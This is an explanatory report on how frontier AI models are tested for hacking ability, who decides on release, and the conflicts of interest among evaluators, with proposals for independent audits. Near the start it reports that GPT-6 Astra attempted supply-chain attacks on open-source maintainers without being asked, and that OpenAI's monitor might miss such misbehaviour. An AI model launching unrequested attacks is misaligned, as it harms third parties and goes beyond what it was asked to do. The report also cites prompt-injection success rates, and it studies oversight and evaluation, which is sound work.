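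Four private firms also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. In simulations, independent testers saw Astra attempt supply-chain attacks without being asked to. These were apparently the same tests that AISI reported later in September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described these results in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Socket sells protection against such attacks, but its criticism is fair because far more people read announcements than system cards.

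OpenAI evidently knew about the finding and released the model anyway. That was defensible if its monitoring works as intended, since the testers had run Astra without the usual filters. But OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after a harmful action has happened.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The US government had also reviewed Astra, but that review was voluntary and gave the government no formal veto. Irregular, AISI and the four firms could supply evidence, and OpenAI was free to decide how much weight to give it.

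As a compromise, the release at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. Approved defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the rate was 7.4% for ordinary Astra and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue access.

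A restriction on this scale could greatly reduce the number of attackers who benefit from the model, but an attacker with a stolen Daybreak Blue account would get most of the help that the ordinary product refuses. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's most advanced attack requests.

### What a short lead is worth

Critics can argue that such restrictions achieve little because attackers will soon have equally good models, and there is substantial evidence for this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over AISI's simulated company as often as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did, and GPT-5.5's system card appeared in the same month as Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview. By June, an open model was only four to seven months behind the best closed models on AISI's tests.

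Some thresholds incorporate this reasoning. Amazon, for instance, counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public tools already provide. This is the right way to measure how much one release adds, but it is a poor rule for a whole industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Each developer could truthfully say that its model adds little to what is available, while the models together make attacks much easier.

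The reply to the critics is that defenders can use even a few months to close flaws permanently. In the invented power-company example, releasing the model raises yearly harm from $20 million to $60 million, so a four-month delay brings a one-time saving of about $13 million, provided attackers have no equivalent in the meantime. If defenders also use those months to cut attackers' chance of success after release from 3% to 2%, yearly harm will be $40 million instead of $60 million, a saving of $20 million every year the improvement lasts.

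Most of the value of a lead therefore comes from repairs, which remain useful after a competitor releases a similar model. They will not stop a later model that finds different flaws, and they do not help a company until it installs them.

Defenders probably also need the head start more than attackers do. Murray and colleagues left AI-assisted defence out of their models partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. A criminal can try a new tool the day it appears, whereas a power company has to approve it, test the fixes it suggests and find a time to install them.

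How much defenders can do in a few months varies widely. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a single version of Firefox, but by late May open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them from Anthropic's scan. A power company may have at most one planned shutdown in four months for installing patches, so its best use of the time is to disconnect exposed equipment and restrict the links between its office and its plant.

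While release is delayed, defenders outside the programme cannot use the model either. The Frontier Model Forum says developers must weigh the benefits to defenders along with the risks. Admitting defenders in stages, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, lets more of them use the model without giving attackers the same access.

Deciding when to end the restriction is harder. The developer can count the flaws its model has found and the patches that suppliers have published, but a power company is safer only after it has installed the patches. Anthropic's published figures cover patches but not their installation.

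## Conflicts of interest and proposed remedies

Almost everyone who supplies evidence for a release decision can gain or lose from the outcome. An evaluator may want another contract, a security company may want customers, and a government agency may want to use the model itself. These conflicts of interest give readers a reason to check a finding, but they are not evidence of bias, because a tester with a reason to distort a result may still report it honestly. To show bias, someone would have to compare the result with a disinterested tester's result under the same conditions.

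### The developer chooses and pays the evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would put evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

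Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to bring Claude to large organisations, and Accenture said that about 30,000 of its staff would be trained on it. The group planned products for regulated industries, including health care and the public sector. An Accenture evaluator who found that Claude could help someone shut down a hospital would be criticising a product that colleagues sell to the health industry. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this conflict. Accenture also does business with Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, as a partner in its scheme for bringing cyber models to customers.

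In its defence, Anthropic says that the work is urgent and that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. It wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The urgency and the lack of a funding system are fair reasons to pay an evaluator for now, but not to pick one that also promotes the product. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independence requires, at a minimum, that developers not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business.

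Some evaluators think it is acceptable to take payment from the companies they evaluate, under certain conditions. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has an incentive to please the company so that it will be hired again.

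METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. If he is right, taking individuals off particular evaluations is more realistic than looking for an organisation with no ties.

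### Access to the next model and control of the report

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its next model. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products incentivize "a cordial relationship" with those companies.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows how much of an evaluation the developer controls. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio therefore reduced the scope of its work. There is no sign it softened its conclusions, but even an honest evaluator will find less in a smaller test. SecureBio studies biological risks, but short notice is common across the field. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which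 studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Developers may also want a say in the report. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic has since accepted that it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio, still need its approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic until the review is over, whether or not Anthropic intends it.

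A developer needs to see the draft so that it can correct factual errors and catch details that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would tell readers whether a redaction matters to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also record the company's objections and how the auditors dealt with them. Both proposals would take little effort, and neither requires a developer to reveal real secrets.

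Evaluators depend on the developer's employees as well. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are afraid will tell evaluators less.

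### Security companies and other early-access partners

Security companies have the opposite incentive from a paid evaluator, since alarm about a model can help them sell protection against it. Dragos used Claude Mythos Preview before its general release and sells monitoring for industrial networks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing and sell defences to companies that might worry about Mythos.

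Security vendors argue that their experience stopping attacks qualifies them well to judge a new attack tool. Dragos also published results that made Mythos look less impressive, including the number of reported flaws that turned out to be false or overrated. Readers can therefore give Dragos's figures more weight than a vendor's general warning that AI attacks are coming. Nobody knows how much vendors exaggerate or how cautious contractors are, so readers can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

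Other partners have a financial stake in Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both Glasswing launch partners, have invested in the company and sell it computing power. Glasswing's members also shared up to $100 million in usage credits. A partner that wants to protect its investment or keep its free access has little reason to say publicly that using the model wasted its engineers' time.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for testimonials than for repairs. Anthropic reports that several partners found bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but those partners have reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which benefits from the claim. A software maker is unlikely to write, test and ship hundreds of patches for nonexistent flaws to please a supplier, and outsiders can examine many patches after their release.

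The ties could also influence which companies Anthropic chooses as partners. Its first group left out many suppliers of industrial equipment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic chose partners for commercial reasons, and most of them make widely used software. But an excluded supplier could not easily check whether commercial reasons affected the choice, because Anthropic had not published specific enough selection criteria.

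### Governments that test, buy and promote AI

A government may buy the models it tests. The NSA belongs to the US Defense Department, which in 2025 announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A buyer has a good reason to test thoroughly, since it will suffer if the product is dangerous, but it may be less willing to publish a bad result about a supplier it depends on.

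Governments also want AI companies to succeed. Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers both safety research and support for the country's National AI Plan, according to ANU (2026). The conflict is mild here because the agreement, as ANU describes it, does not require Australia to judge whether a model is fit for release. An agency that had to make that judgment would find it harder to reconcile the two aims.

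Government testers without legal powers also need to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the collaboration as voluntary. Needing developers' goodwill has evidently not stopped UK AISI from publishing results that embarrass them, including Astra's unrequested attacks in simulations.

Political appointees could also distort findings, either softening them to please the industry or exaggerating them to punish a company. The White House has reportedly asked staff at the US testing centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), to report informally to one of its offices. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the order's secrecy makes it easier for the administration to intervene against companies. It contrasts the order with drug approval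 and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually review.

Elected leaders ought to answer for national security decisions, as defenders of the arrangement can argue, but voters can hold them to account only if some record of the test results survives and eventually becomes public.

### The NSA's two roles

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director determines the classified threshold for a covered frontier model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order also gives the director the final decision on which models meet that threshold. BGR interprets the order the same way, though the order's wording is ambiguous.

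An agency that both sets the threshold and assesses models against it could adjust the threshold for a particular model without outsiders knowing. The NSA might have reasons to do so. It breaks into foreign networks, so it may want a low threshold, which would give it early access to as many capable models as possible. If it were short of staff, a high threshold would reduce its workload. The federation points out that even without such motives, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch an honest mistake.

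The NSA's staff may be the best qualified to write a hacking test and interpret its results. The order requires the NSA director to consult several other officials, but they all work for the same administration, and consultation does not give any of them the means to rerun a test.

### Whether the conflicts have changed any findings

No published study appears to show that one of these conflicts changed a finding about a frontier model's hacking ability. The best evidence that such conflicts can matter comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

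Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. In the treatment group, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements ("backchecks").

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that should have failed. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

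The factory audit experiment is much stronger evidence than a list of suspicious relationships, because it compared auditors with different incentives doing the same job. We can't infer from it how large the effect would be in AI. It also changed assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Measuring a chimney is also simpler than measuring a model's hacking ability. An auditor who wants to please a factory has to write down a false number, whereas an AI evaluator could report every number truthfully but stop trying to elicit the model's hacking ability a little early. That bias would be harder to detect, and even the evaluator might not notice it.

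The tests of Astra show how hard it is to infer bias from results alone. Irregular, which has repeatedly worked for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own staff reported two. The two teams tested Astra under different conditions, so the difference may not mean that Irregular was lenient toward its client. OpenAI also published the more alarming result, so it does not seem to have wanted a reassuring one.

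Researchers could test for bias more directly by using backchecks, as in Gujarat. A second evaluator, paid from another source, would repeat a random tenth of the tasks on the same checkpoint, with the same tools and number of attempts. One comparison would prove little, but if the second evaluator's scores were consistently higher over several releases, the gap would be hard to explain without bias. Developers would have to keep the checkpoint available for a few more days.

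### What financial auditing added

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their own auditors. Accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere led Congress to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The law also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks.

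Brundage and colleagues describe other protections. Auditors cannot hold a financial stake in the client, and rules restrict the consulting and other services they can sell it. People who move between an audit firm and a client may face a cooling-off period. Under some rules, a client threatens the audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees.

Several of these rules would be easy to copy. Limits on evaluators' other services would rule out an arrangement like Accenture's, or at least make the companies separate the two businesses. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose evaluators, so that the people trying to launch a model would not also pick who tests it. Neither body is as independent as a regulator, but giving them this role would not require a new law.

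The fee limit is harder to apply because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each and break the rule with all of them. It could take on customers outside frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but would then have fewer staff free to assess a new model when it arrived. Long cooling-off periods could also exclude many of the best specialists, so the paper suggests letting recent AI company employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake in the developer.

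These rules have made client payment tolerable, but they have not removed the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues say financial auditing turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, even though the oversight board had existed for several years. Rules on fees also cannot give AI evaluators the protection that financial auditors get from mandatory audits. A listed company that dismisses a difficult auditor must find another, while a developer that dismisses a difficult evaluator before a launch can often go ahead without one.

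### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence a report deserves, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for doing so. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with several checkpoints and filters on or off | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
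| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, plus internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

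An audit's AAL indicates how much confidence its findings deserve, not how dangerous the model is. An AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-1 audit could find no evidence that a model can carry out new cyberattacks, while relying mostly on the developer's description of what is being tested. A power company reading both reports should worry more about the first, despite its higher level.

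A January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and considers the two higher levels not yet feasible. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, less time than even an AAL-1 audit usually takes. METR's continuing work inside Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some ways, but METR does not have access to model architecture.

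Independence rules become stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, published terms and more diverse sources of income for auditors. The requirement that someone other than the developer pay for the audit starts at AAL-3, so the paper's best protection against client payment applies only to audits that nobody can yet perform. The paper also says the field should make progress on other ways to pay by the end of 2026.

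Proposed sources of funding include insurers, a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, and business customers in high-risk sectors. Insurers and regulators are particularly favored as payers, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, but no one model is recommended over the others. Money need not be the obstacle, since AAL-1 audits of 20 releases a year would cost $12 million at the upper estimate, while Anthropic alone expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its work with Accenture.

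The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all get more work if developers followed its advice. The proposals would also impose stricter rules on those organisations, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for them. A more practical limitation for infrastructure is that an audit could reach AAL-2 without testing any industrial controllers, so a water utility would need to check the audit's scope as well as its level.

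### Gray Swan's self-funded tests

An evaluator can avoid some conflicts by paying for its own tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a public tracker that compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the company's stated policy is to fund these evaluations independently and control the findings.

Gray Swan still has business ties to Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. The two companies developed 12 new safety benchmarks together. But Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the least resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks on it succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This difference would matter to a utility that let an AI agent read emails from the public.

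Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. An OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating on the tracker's tasks. That result may be accurate, and Google's models beat OpenAI's on prompt injection. Neither result shows whether the conflicts affect Gray Swan's work, because readers cannot know what scores a company without those ties would have reported. Other testers can rerun the comparison on publicly available models, which is a better safeguard than a promise of independence.

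The approach is harder to use before release. Gray Swan can pay to test a public product without the developer's consent, but it would need that consent to test an unreleased model. Paying for its own tests removes one source of pressure, but the developer still controls access.

### Federal research centres as assessors

On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published its proposal for dealing with the NSA's two roles. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate federally funded research and development centres to assess models under Executive Order 14409. The Federation names parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University as candidates.

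Under this plan, a centre would test the model against the government's standard and pass its assessment to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The federation compares this process to FedRAMP, the government's procedure for approving cloud services. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity projects.

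Federally funded research and development centres are less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. That relationship should help the centre give objective advice, but it may also make the centre hesitate to contradict its main source of work. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so the plan would provide a useful technical check on the NSA but not a fully independent one.

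One improvement would be to include a centre that answers to another department. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which the Energy Department sponsors, already runs a model of a water treatment plant and could use it to test for risks to water systems that a general hacking benchmark may leave out. But the laboratory has worked with Anthropic, so it would have to disclose that partnership, and a different laboratory might need to assess Anthropic's models.

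The federation admits that another assessor would require more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have staff and government contracts. It does not say how many days the work would take. The order gives the government at most 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model. If a centre spent ten of those days on its own tests before the NSA began, the NSA would have 20 left. The centre and the NSA could test at the same time, but would need more staff and computing power. Extending the period would delay access for the power and water companies waiting to use the model on their own systems. Parallel testing seems the better choice, with a longer review only if the two teams disagree.

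Under the second part of the proposal, NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for giving trusted partners access based on an organisation's function. A company that supplies controllers to hundreds of waterworks could then argue that it qualifies even if it has never bought anything from the developer. The developer and the government would not have to choose that company, but they would find it harder to defend a list full of investors and large customers. Publishing criteria would take much less time than building a new assessment system, so NIST could do it first.

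### What the new laws and the White House accord require

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The developer hires the auditor, and so normally chooses and pays it. The yearly audit also does not test each new model. It may confirm that a company followed its published framework, but this is not much help if the company has committed to outside testing only "as appropriate".

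California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would check AI companies against safety criteria, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. A register makes it easier to find auditors and, if the state enforces standards, to exclude bad ones. Even with a register, the developer would normally choose and pay its own auditor.

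Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that calls for them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump described it as "morally binding". Each company can choose its own auditor, and CNBC reported that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR could presumably both satisfy the accord, although Anthropic pays only one of them.

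| Arrangement | Status | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with yearly audits from 2028 | Developer | Normally the developer |
| California's register | Law | Normally the developer | Normally the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Left open |
| Federal research centres | Proposal | Defense Department | Federal government |
| Gujarat experiment | Completed | Random assignment | Central pool |

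In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would also rely on independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft language for the bill, wants the government to license these organisations. He argues that evaluators who depend on large developers for income could otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". An evaluator could lose its licence for doing that, provided the government inspected its work, but a developer could still pick the most agreeable licensed firm.

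California could get closer to the Gujarat system by using its register to assign auditors. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the state would pick an auditor at random from those qualified for the job. A developer could object if the auditor worked for a competitor, but not because the auditor was known to be strict. For hacking tests on industrial equipment, the state might find only one or two qualified teams. Random selection would then make little difference, but because of the common fund, those teams still wouldn't rely on the developer for their next fee.
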